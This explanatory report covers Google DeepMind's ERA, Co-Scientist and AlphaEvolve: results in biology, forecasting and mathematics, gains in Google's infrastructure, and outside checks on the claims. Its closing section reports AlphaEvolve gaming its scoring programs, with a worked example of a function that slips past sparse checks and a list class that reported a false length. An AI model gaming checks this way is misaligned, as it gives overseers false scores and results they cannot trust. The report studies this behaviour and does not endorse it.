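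ERA stores the programs as a tree, in which each rewrite is a branch of the program it came from. To choose which program to rewrite next, it strikes a balance between picking the best one so far and picking at random. Always picking the best could leave it stuck on an approach that can't be improved further, while picking at random would waste most of its attempts. The balance lets ERA return to an older program when one line of changes stops helping.

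Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on 16 beginner-friendly contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. ERA ranked well above the best of 1,000 separate attempts by a language model, which suggests that the improvement came from building on earlier programs and not just from making many attempts.

In biology, the team tested ERA on a common problem with data from single cells. Two laboratories can measure gene activity in the same kind of cell and get different numbers because their equipment or procedures differ. Nearly 300 tools try to remove these "batch effects" while keeping the real differences between cells. A public benchmark compares the best tools on six datasets using 13 measures.

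ERA's best program scored 14% higher overall than the best published method. It combined two known tools, ComBat, which adjusts the data for broad differences between laboratories, and BBKNN, which links similar cells from different laboratories. ERA first tried applying ComBat before BBKNN on its 429th attempt. To avoid overfitting, the team tuned the programs on a separate dataset. But ERA's prompt included the code for the scoring measures, so ERA could optimize for them directly, which the designers of a general-purpose tool may not have done.

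Aygün and colleagues then compared different sources of ideas. Each idea went to ERA, which wrote a program and tried to improve it:

| Source of the idea | Programs | Beat every published method |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, or no guidance | 11 | 6 |
| Two of those methods combined | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports | 9 | 4 |
| Co-Scientist | 12 | 1 |

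Co-Scientist did worst by a wide margin. Two of its 12 ideas scored below a control method that does not correct batch effects. Twelve ideas on one problem is a small sample, and ERA may have implemented some of them badly. Still, the scores were based on automated tests against real data rather than on Gemini's preferences, and pairing known methods worked much better.

The other detailed result was on forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collects weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combines them into one, which has been the standard to beat. Forecasters give a range of outcomes, and the score penalises wide ranges and ranges that miss the true number. For example, a team might be 80% confident that there will be 100 to 140 admissions. If the true number falls inside that range, the penalty is the range's width,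 40. If the true number is 150, the penalty rises by ten points for each of the ten admissions outside the range, to 140. The final score is a weighted average over many such ranges.

ERA's model had an average score of 26 for the 2024–25 season, compared with 29 for the combined forecast (lower is better). ERA also produced better versions of six out of eight existing models from short public descriptions. The other two versions lacked outside data that the original teams had used. However, Aygün and colleagues ran the test after the season, on data available in May 2025. The other teams had to forecast live, when hospital reports can be incomplete, so ERA had an advantage if the figures had since been corrected.

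ERA also wrote software for labelling satellite images, predicting the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish brain and calculating difficult integrals.

### Gemini for Science

Google announced a wider release of its research tools on 19 May 2026, the day the *Nature* papers appeared. Kohli and Matias, in *Gemini for Science*, describe three experimental tools that Google opened to researchers gradually. Hypothesis Generation is a version of Co-Scientist, Computational Discovery uses ERA and AlphaEvolve to write and score thousands of programs, and Literature Insights searches papers and arranges their results in tables. Google also released "Science Skills", which let AI agents use more than 30 databases and tools in the life sciences.

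Companies can get similar systems through Google's cloud business. The drug maker Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories were already trying Co-Scientist, while the chemicals company BASF was using AlphaEvolve on its supply chains. Kohli and Matias give no figures for what these customers gained.

A tool that suggests experiments could also help someone plan a dangerous one. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) says that the laboratory commissioned independent tests for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and built filters to flag unethical research goals. Gottweis and colleagues had earlier tested the system with 1,200 harmful goals and about 2,000 safe ones. They reported that it passed every check, but called the analysis preliminary and did not publish the harmful goals.

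### The end of the AlphaFold team

In late July 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold, the project that had established the laboratory's reputation in science. Most of the original authors had moved to other work over the previous year, including Gemini, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, and some had joined Isomorphic Labs, Google's sister company for drug discovery. Nearly a quarter of the full-time Google DeepMind authors had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

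John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, was among those who left. Earlier in 2026, he and his colleague Jonas Adler had joined an internal team trying to improve Google's AI coding. Both then decided to move to Anthropic, along with another AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the laboratory's AI for Science team, told the newspaper that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. "The strategy has evolved," he said. The laboratory now also builds Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work. Kohli's (2026) essay in the journal *Dædalus*, *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, had described the older approach as using AI on the hardest "root node" bottlenecks in science.

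The reorganisation may matter less to biologists than it sounds. Randolph reported in August, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that AlphaFold's database and prediction server were still available and that outside researchers had already reproduced and extended much of the work. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told her that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. John Moult, who co-founded the contest AlphaFold dominated in 2020, said the decision was "not surprising" because the company had chosen a problem where it could clearly show success, and had succeeded. He added that many related problems remain unsolved, such as predicting how proteins change shape as they work.

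The contest compared predictions with protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet released, so its organisers had an answer key that no AI model had written. General research assistants have many more uses than AlphaFold, but it is harder to know when they are right.

### How much faster is science?

Tools like these have sped up some stages of research. AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure in minutes or hours, giving biologists a starting point that would otherwise take months or years of experiments. ERA can try hundreds of versions of a program, which few scientists have time to do. Kohli and Matias say that Science Skills cut a complex genetic analysis from hours to minutes, although that result comes from the company's own early test.

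The evidence for Co-Scientist is mostly the experience of a few users. In the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the request and about three hours reviewing the results. The scientists involved said the system did work that would otherwise have taken them days or even weeks. This is their estimate rather than a timed comparison, and it covers only the search for ideas.

That search may be a small part of a project. If a study takes two years and choosing the hypothesis takes one month, removing that month saves about 4% of the time. Cells still have to grow, and a promising drug still has to go through animal studies and clinical trials. Hassabis similarly expects experiments to slow any self-improvement loop in AI research.

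Producing better ideas could save much more time than producing ideas faster. If one candidate in ten works, a laboratory will test ten on average to find one that works, but if one in two works, it will test only two. Researchers could measure whether Co-Scientist helps in this way by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without it, then counting the confirmed results after a fixed time. Its published successes aren't enough to tell, because they don't show what the same scientists would have found without it.

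Generating ideas faster can lengthen the queue for experiments. Co-Scientist gave the oncologists 30 leukaemia candidates, and they tested only five in the laboratory. Gottweis and colleagues say that testing its hypotheses on a large scale isn't feasible, and that careless use could flood science with low-quality work. In the long run they hope to connect Co-Scientist to automated laboratories, which would run the experiments and return the results. Real data would then replace some of Gemini's judgements, but only as fast as the experiments could produce it.

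## May 2025: AlphaEvolve and Gemini's own training stack

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, on 14 May 2025. It works only on problems that a computer can score, so its users don't have to wait for cells to grow to find out whether an idea is right, as Co-Scientist's users do. Before the announcement, Google had spent over a year using it on the data centres, chips and software that train and run its own AI.

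### What the user supplies

The user gives AlphaEvolve a plain-language description of the problem, a program that already solves it (even if badly) and a function that scores programs. AlphaEvolve can change only the parts of the code that are marked as editable. The starting program has to run, but it can be a few functions that return constants. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the manual for the commercial version, tells customers not to use AlphaEvolve on incomplete code or on problems that older methods can solve exactly.

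The scoring function returns one or more numbers, and AlphaEvolve tries to raise them. For a graph problem, the function might check that a graph has the required property and return its size, which takes almost no time. For a machine learning problem, it might have to train a neural network and measure the result.

Google DeepMind said it set up most of its AlphaEvolve experiments on more than 50 open mathematical problems within hours. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, spent many months finding constraints they hadn't written down and scores that led the search to valid answers.

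### One round of the search

The loop at the centre of AlphaEvolve is short. This is a simplified form of the one in Google DeepMind's white paper:

```
store the starting program and its scores in the database
repeat until the computing budget runs out:
    parent, inspirations = sample(database)
    prompt = build_prompt(parent, inspirations)
    edit   = language_model(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)
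    scores = evaluate(child)
    store child and its scores in the database
return the best program
```

Many copies of this loop run at once. A task may involve hundreds or thousands of proposed changes, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

The developers illustrate one round with a program that trains a small neural network to recognise images. The network is right 86.2% of the time when trained with the current version (the parent) and 79.6% with an earlier version (an inspiration). The prompt contains the code and scores of both versions and a request for a new idea. The language model suggests that the network is too small, increases the number of building blocks from three to six and switches to a training method that penalises large weights. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, trains the new network and scores it. If the new program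 scores well, it can become a parent in a later round.

Prompts can also include equations, research papers and instructions from the user, and AlphaEvolve can randomly change the wording to get more varied answers. It can also have the language model write some of the instructions and evolve them in a separate database, much as Promptbreeder did.

AlphaEvolve uses two Gemini models to propose changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast, so it can try many ideas, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but more capable and occasionally makes a much better suggestion. The best mix presumably depends on how much computing each test takes. When a test takes a second, AlphaEvolve can try many quick guesses. Some of its tests take around 100 hours of computing, and then it makes sense to wait for a better guess.

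The models usually return edits instead of whole programs. Each edit contains an exact piece of the current code and its replacement, so a model can change a program of several hundred lines without repeating the rest. FunSearch, by comparison, evolved at most 20 lines.

### Testing programs and keeping variety

AlphaEvolve can test programs in stages, moving to harder cases only if the results on easier ones are good enough. For example, if 1,000 new programs each needed a two-hour test, testing them all would take 2,000 hours. Eliminating 90% of them first with a one-minute test would cut the total to about 217 hours. However, the short test could eliminate a program that would have done well on the long one.

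Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity, although the developers hadn't optimised AlphaEvolve for this. Scoring programs on several measures often helped even when the user cared about only one. The developers suggest that programs succeeding in different ways give the language models more varied examples to work from.

Like ERA, AlphaEvolve can't always build on its best program, so its database draws on two older techniques to keep variety. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher. The other technique keeps several populations, or "islands", mostly separate, which stops one early success from taking over the whole search.

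Good programs can take many rounds to develop. In one search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the best program came from 15 successive changes.

### Which parts matter

The developers removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see how much each contributed. They tested it on two mathematical tasks, the search for faster matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

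| Part removed | What AlphaEvolve did instead | Matrix task | Sphere task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Always began with the original program | Worse | Worse |
| Context | Gave the models no explicit background on the problem | Worse | Worse |
| Evolved prompts | Used no instructions written by the model | Worse | No test |
| Whole-file changes | Changed only one function | Worse | No test |
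| Mix of models | Used one small model | Worse | No test |

Each result is an average over three runs, which is few for a random search. Both tasks are mathematical, so the tests don't show which parts mattered in Google's data centres.

The small-model result is the most relevant to self-improvement. FunSearch gained nothing from larger language models, so a better Gemini would not have made it better at finding algorithms. AlphaEvolve does get better as its models improve, which a feedback loop requires. The developers did not measure how much a given improvement in Gemini adds to AlphaEvolve's results.

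### Four uses inside Google

Google DeepMind reported four changes to Google's computing systems:

| Change | Reported gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing | Simulation, a test on recent workloads that the search hadn't seen, and measurements after release |
| Simpler TPU circuit | No figure | TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly |
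| Kernel for training Gemini | 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% | Timing on real TPUs, including matrix shapes that the search hadn't seen |
| Attention code for GPUs | 32% faster | Random inputs during the search, after which human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for every input |

These are Google's own measurements on systems that outsiders can't test. The announcement gives the last figure as "up to" 32.5%.

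**Assigning jobs.** Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each job to a machine. If a machine has run out of memory, it can't take another job even if half of its processors are idle, and the idle capacity is "stranded". AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using and found a new one that is only a few lines long. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

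−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. The rule therefore prefers machines whose free processors and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. For a job that needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory, two machines might compare like this:

| Machine | Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
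|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 4 processors, 16 GB |
| B | 16 processors, 20 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 12 processors, 4 GB |

The job goes to A because placing it on B would leave 12 processors with only 4 GB of memory between them, which few other jobs could use.

Borg scores machines only after checking that they can run the job, so a bad rule might waste capacity but couldn't put a job where it doesn't fit. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's rule to one from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

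A 0.7% saving across Google's computing is larger than the saving from a 1% cut in Gemini's training time, unless training Gemini takes over 70% of that computing. But the rule balances ordinary processors and memory, and Google DeepMind did not say how much of the recovered capacity went to AI.

Chip designers describe circuits in a language called Verilog, and synthesis tools turn the description into logic gates. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that TPUs use to multiply matrices, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. The developers acknowledge that the synthesis tools found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would probably have been just as efficient without AlphaEvolve. But AlphaEvolve found the saving earlier and in a form that designers could read.

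AlphaEvolve sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, which is the operation a language model uses to relate each piece of a text to the others. It edited low-level code that a compiler had produced, which engineers don't normally change by hand. The kernel ran 32% faster, and the steps before and after it ran 15% faster. The code was for running a finished model on GPUs, so the gains would make AI cheaper to use but not to train. The developers suggested that compilers might adopt such improvements, but did not report putting this one into service.

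A kernel is a small program that a chip runs over and over. The Gemini kernel multiplies matrices too large for the chip's fastest memory, so it cuts them into tiles. If the tiles are too small, the chip wastes time moving data, and if they are too large, they don't fit. For example, cutting two 8,000×8,000 matrices into 1,000×1,000 tiles produces 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 small multiplications, while 2,000×2,000 tiles produce 64 larger ones. The best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Google's specialists had written a rule for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve found a better one.

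The tile size affects the kernel's speed but not the arithmetic, so AlphaEvolve could not introduce a mathematical error. The developers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the rest for the final test. Google then put the rule into production. The developers do not say who approved it, but they thank Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then the laboratory's chief technology officer, for reviewing the work.

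The search took days. The white paper compares this with several months of engineering, but the announcement compares it with weeks.

### The most the kernel could save

A 23% gain in the kernel became a 1% gain in training because the kernel takes up only a small part of training time. Call that part f. If the kernel's running time fell by 23%, then

0.23 × f = 1%, so f is about 4.3%

"23% faster" could also mean that the kernel does 23% more work per second. Its running time would then fall to 1/1.23 of the original, a cut of 18.7%, and

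0.187 × f = 1%, so f is about 5.3%

Alexander Novikov, one of AlphaEvolve's lead developers, told VentureBeat that the team had improved the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%, which supports the lower estimate. Rounding adds more uncertainty than this ambiguity. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the lower estimate becomes a range of 2.2% to 6.5%.

Speeding up the kernel can save no more than the time it takes now, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Suppose the kernel takes 4.3% of training time and each new version of AlphaEvolve cuts its remaining time by another 23%. Although each round would speed up the kernel by the same proportion, the savings would shrink, from about 1% of the original training time to 0.77%, 0.59%, 0.46% and so on. They would approach a total of 4.3%, with the first ten rounds saving 4%.

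AlphaEvolve has to move on to other components to keep speeding up Gemini's training, and in 2025 people chose which ones. "We try to identify critical pieces that can be accelerated," Novikov told VentureBeat.

### How the laboratory described the loop

Google DeepMind's announcement credited AlphaEvolve with making AI training more efficient, "including training the large language models underlying AlphaEvolve itself". The white paper called the kernel a "novel instance" of Gemini optimising its own training.

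The saving goes to a later model, because the existing one has already been trained. The closing discussion of the AlphaEvolve paper refers to "future versions" of the system's language models. It describes the gains as "moderate" and gives the time for the feedback loops that improve the next AlphaEvolve as "on the order of months". The search for a better kernel took only days, but Google also had to adopt the result, train a new Gemini and connect AlphaEvolve to it.

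The developers suggested that AlphaEvolve could also improve Gemini through distillation, which means training the next Gemini to do unaided some of what the current one achieves only with AlphaEvolve's long searches. They thought this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve as well, but in May 2025 it was only a proposal, without results.

Matej Balog, who co-led the research, and Pushmeet Kohli discussed whether any of this amounted to self-improving AI on the podcast No Priors in June 2025.

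### What could follow the first 1%

In the feedback model, a 1% saving could be a one-off (r is 0), the first of a series of savings that fade away (r stays below some fixed value under 1), or the start of gains that compound (r is 1 or more).

The 1% figure is consistent with all three cases, but a rough estimate suggests that the feedback from one kernel is weak. Suppose Google uses the time it saves to give the next Gemini 1% more training, and that this makes AlphaEvolve 1% better at finding savings, which is probably generous. If the next AlphaEvolve would otherwise have found another 1% saving, it now finds 1.01%. Only the extra 0.01 percentage points come from the original saving, so r is 0.01, and the first saving eventually yields about 1.01% in total instead of 1%.

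The same reasoning gives a general formula:

r = e × G

G is the total saving that the next AlphaEvolve would find anyway. The elasticity e is the percentage by which this saving grows when Gemini gets 1% more training. If G is 1%, r reaches 1 only if e is 100, meaning 1% more training would have to double the saving. If G is 20%, an e of 5 is enough. A strong loop would therefore need large savings from many parts of the training stack.

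The estimate leaves out other kinds of feedback. Engineers who no longer spend months on a kernel can work on something else, and distillation might improve Gemini much more than 1% of extra training would. Both would raise r, but Google DeepMind has not published a measurement of either effect.

A bigger saving next time wouldn't show that the first one had helped produce it, because Gemini also improves for reasons unrelated to AlphaEvolve. To test this, researchers could run the same AlphaEvolve search with two versions of Gemini, one trained with the extra computing and one without. But with a gain as small as 1%, random variation between runs would probably hide the difference.

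### What Google claimed a year later

On 7 May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had gone from pilot tests to being a core part of Google's infrastructure. Chip designers now used it regularly on the next generation of TPUs. Dean said it had proposed a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that Google built it into the chip, and called this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The company did not say how much power or space the circuit saved, or whether synthesis tools would have found the same improvement.

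AlphaEvolve also found better rules for choosing what to discard when a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, fills up. Good choices avoid fetching the same data again. Google DeepMind said that the search took two days, compared with months for a team of people. In Spanner, Google's database, AlphaEvolve cut write amplification, the amount of data written to storage for each unit a user asks to save, by 20%. It also produced ideas for compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip, that reduced the storage space software takes up by almost 9%.

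Some other uses were closer to AI research. Google DeepMind listed the building blocks of neural networks, the generation of synthetic data and safety measures for its most advanced models, but gave no measured gains for these.

The company concluded that the next breakthroughs would come from algorithms that can "learn, evolve and optimize themselves". Its report shows that AlphaEvolve had found savings in many more parts of the stack, which would raise G in the formula above. But the company did not update the 1% figure for Gemini's training, add up the savings or say whether earlier ones had made later ones possible, so the report can't show that r had risen.

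Another Google project from the same month used AlphaEvolve to speed up fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it but is extremely slow. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaEvolve on 100 TPUs. Within 24 hours it had made one important operation 2.5 times as fast as the experts' version, and two others 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The biggest single gain came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which nearly halved the time of the step it was in.

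The evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran each new program on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the right answers. It also rejected programs that weakened the encryption. Without these checks, a program that skipped part of the work would earn a high score for speed. Gorantala and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve minimise the time for the whole operation, because speeding up one part often doesn't make the whole much faster, as with the Gemini kernel.

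A programmer reviewed the best program that passed these tests before it went into use, then merged it into the software library. An automatic proof that the old and new programs always give the same results could reduce the need for this review, but Gorantala and colleagues call that an unsolved research problem.

### Release to customers

Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). All of Google's cloud customers got access on 9 July 2026. Gemini writes the new programs on Google's computers, but customers can run the evaluator on their own machines and send back only the scores. A company can therefore use AlphaEvolve without sharing its test data with Google.

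Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, collected results from early customers. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the speed of one of its largest systems for training AI models after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. That halves the training time, a much bigger saving than Gemini's 1%. Klarna optimised a whole training process, while the Gemini result came from one kernel that specialists had already tuned. The biggest savings may also be in code that experts have worked on less, and a laboratory that trains the most advanced models has probably already found many of the easy savings.

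Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran AlphaEvolve with the Frontier supercomputer in what Google calls a "closed-loop" system. Here the term means only that the computer tested each program and returned the score automatically. People still chose the problem and set the accuracy rules. At JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, engineering director Dmitrii Batkovich said, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

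James Proud, the head of the chip company Substrate, said that AlphaEvolve's work on the company's manufacturing simulations had shown the potential of AI models "to design their future selves, all the way down to the atoms". Substrate reported that its simulations ran several times faster, which could help it design better chips, but it did not report that those chips had trained a better model. These are all success stories that Google chose to publish, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails to find an improvement.

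## 2025 to 2026: Independent checks on AlphaEvolve

Google chose which of AlphaEvolve's successes to publish, but it published much of the mathematics in full. Anyone with a computer can check whether a new way to multiply matrices or pack spheres is correct, so the arguments since May 2025 have mostly been about how new the results were, how much they matter and how much of the work people did.

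### The 48-multiplication method

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers of the form x + yi, where i² = −1) in 48 multiplications. Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 49. Google DeepMind called the new method "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting".

But mathematicians had known since the late 1960s how to use fewer than 49, provided that the entries commute, meaning that ab = ba. Each entry of the answer combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second, as a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd showed that this equals

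(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) + (a₃ + b₄)(a₄ + b₃) − a₁a₂ − a₃a₄ − b₁b₂ − b₃b₄

This takes 48 multiplications because many of the products are shared. The first two products are different for each of the 16 entries, which makes 32. The products a₁a₂ and a₃a₄ depend only on the row, so the four rows need eight, and the four columns need another eight. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

These methods fail on large matrices cut into blocks. Multiplying out (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) gives a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁, and the identity needs b₂a₂ to equal a₂b₂. That is true of numbers but not of blocks. For example, let P be the 2×2 matrix whose only non-zero entry is a 1 in the top right, and Q the one with its 1 in the bottom left. PQ has its 1 in the top left, while QP has it in the bottom right. Waksman's method can still multiply large matrices of numbers directly, but its saving doesn't compound:

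| Method | Multiplications, 4×4 | Multiplications, 1,024×1,024 | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | 1,074 million | Yes |
| Waksman (1970) | 46 | 538 million | No |
| Strassen (1969) | 49 | 282 million | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | 255 million | Yes |

AlphaEvolve's method lowers the exponent from about 2.807 to 2.792. Google DeepMind acknowledged in a footnote to its white paper that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but can't be applied recursively to matrix blocks. Its claim to have beaten the record is therefore true only of methods that can be applied recursively, which the phrase "in this setting" doesn't make clear.

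The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) raised a different objection in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*. Most matrices in practice contain real numbers, but AlphaEvolve's method multiplies complex numbers, and each complex multiplication takes three real multiplications. He estimated that the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications to multiply two real 4×4 matrices, more than the 49 that Strassen's algorithm needs. He added that he was no expert on the subject.

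Three French mathematicians removed this objection the same month. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, rewrote AlphaEvolve's method with ordinary fractions. They used the fact that, for any invertible matrices U, V and W,

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

One can therefore transform A and B, multiply the results and undo the transformation to recover AB. The transformations only add up entries in fixed proportions, so the method can absorb them into the sums it already computes before and after its multiplications. This changes the coefficients in the sums but keeps the number of multiplications at 48. Dumas and colleagues found a choice of U, V and W that removes every complex coefficient. The new version works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2, which excludes only cases like the modulo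 2 arithmetic of AlphaTensor's record. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one, which takes 63 multiplications where the previous best took 66.

They also mention in a footnote that somebody had announced a similar 48-multiplication result before AlphaEvolve. In a follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) add that this earlier method can't be rewritten without complex numbers. So AlphaEvolve was probably not the first to reach 48 multiplications with complex numbers, but its method led to one that also works with real numbers.

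The practical benefit is small so far, because additions take time too. The version by Dumas and colleagues that uses the fewest operations takes about 7n^2.792 for matrices with n rows. Strassen's original method takes about 7n^2.807, so at 4,096 rows the new method does about 12% less arithmetic. But Winograd later reduced the additions in each step of Strassen's method from 18 to 15, which lowers its total to about 6n^2.807. The new method does less arithmetic than Winograd's version only above roughly 30,000 rows.

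Computers store most numbers approximately, and fast matrix multiplication methods tend to magnify the resulting rounding errors. Dumas and colleagues designed their 2026 version to limit this. When a matrix's size is measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the guaranteed limit on the error grows as n^2.335, compared with n^2.772 for Strassen's method. When size is measured by the largest entry, Strassen's method still has a slightly better guarantee.

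### What "75% matched, 20% improved" measures

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, starting each search from a simple or random solution. It reported that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution, "to the best of our knowledge", in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20% (Google DeepMind, 2025), which leaves about 5% in which it fell short.

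The percentages depend on the choice of problems. According to Davis, the mathematicians Terence Tao, Jordan Ellenberg and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested them, which he took as a sign that the problems were meaningful. But the problems also had to suit AlphaEvolve, which looks for an object that scores well, such as an arrangement of spheres, and can't show that no better object exists.

When AlphaEvolve matches a known solution, that solution may be the best possible, or Gemini may have learned it, or the idea behind it, from its training data. AlphaEvolve may also have found an equally good solution that owes little to earlier work. The 75% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases or show how many attempts or how much computing each problem took. Davis asked the developers to publish those details along with the full list of problems.

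AlphaEvolve's most publicized result was about the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. Isaac Newton thought the number in three dimensions was 12, which mathematicians proved in 1953. The exact number in 11 dimensions is unknown. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, and the best proven upper bound is 868.

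Davis pointed out that this closed 0.36% of the gap, but said mathematicians have sometimes been excited by much smaller gains. He was more interested in how Mikhail Ganzhinov had found the arrangement of 592. Ganzhinov's study of symmetry also set records in 10 and 14 dimensions, so mathematicians could learn something from his method that they could use elsewhere. Davis thought AlphaEvolve's approach was more arbitrary and less likely to lead to further results.

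### The study with Terence Tao

Much of the information Davis wanted appeared in November 2025 in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which described AlphaEvolve's performance on 67 problems, including those where it failed. Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, was a co-author. The study is not fully independent, because Google DeepMind supplied the system and employs another co-author, Adam Zsolt Wagner.

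Quanta Magazine's count of 59 problems matched or improved leaves eight where AlphaEvolve fell short. The improvements varied greatly in size:

| Problem | Best before | AlphaEvolve | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 0.4% |
| A related inequality (higher is better) | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 8% |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 0.7% |
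| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 0.2% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | under 0.001% |

(The two inequalities concern how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. A difference base is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 up to some limit.)

The 8% improvement took two rounds. AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. Georgiev and colleagues saw that result and ran AlphaEvolve for longer. AlphaEvolve also found that gradient-based methods worked well, and it reached 0.961 after several more hours. Other researchers can work on the same published targets, so the "best before" column often depends on when the search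 took place.

Most of these results came from what the researchers call search mode, in which AlphaEvolve writes a program that looks for a solution instead of one that describes it. The program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and starts from the best solution found so far. Calling a language model is slow and expensive compared with testing a candidate, and in search mode a single call can lead to millions of tests. However, the programs are hard to understand, and the solutions are often irregular.

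In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve writes a program that must work for every size of a problem. This is harder, but mathematicians can learn more from the results. One result concerned Kakeya sets in a finite grid where arithmetic wraps around. These sets contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions, Gemini Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. The four-dimensional construction also turned out to be close to one that mathematicians had already published.

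The study also offers some evidence on whether a better language model improves AlphaEvolve, which affects how strong any feedback loop could be. On the first autocorrelation problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per word, so it was more economical overall, and it beat the previous record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the best constructions, however many it tried. Mixing the two models sometimes worked better than using the expensive one alone, perhaps because the cheap one added variety.

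Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had taken the time to look for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Their description is more modest than the white paper's title, which refers to "scientific and algorithmic discovery". Davis criticised that phrase because he saw no evidence that AlphaEvolve would help science outside mathematics.

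### When the search cheats

Georgiev and colleagues often saw AlphaEvolve exploit mistakes in the scoring program. The first problem they attempted involved integrals, which the program could only approximate. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a very irregular function that took advantage of the approximation and earned an impossibly high score.

Suppose, for example, that a function must never be negative, and the scoring program checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at every one of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them. Checking more points narrows the loophole but doesn't close it. Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed set of intervals, so checking one value per interval covers the whole function.

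The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* ran into similar problems. One said that AlphaEvolve had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". The program returned what looked like an ordinary list, but the list reported a false length to the scoring program. Google DeepMind's interface includes an AI critic that looks for known loopholes before a search starts. It caught many, but users still found others during their searches, and one said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

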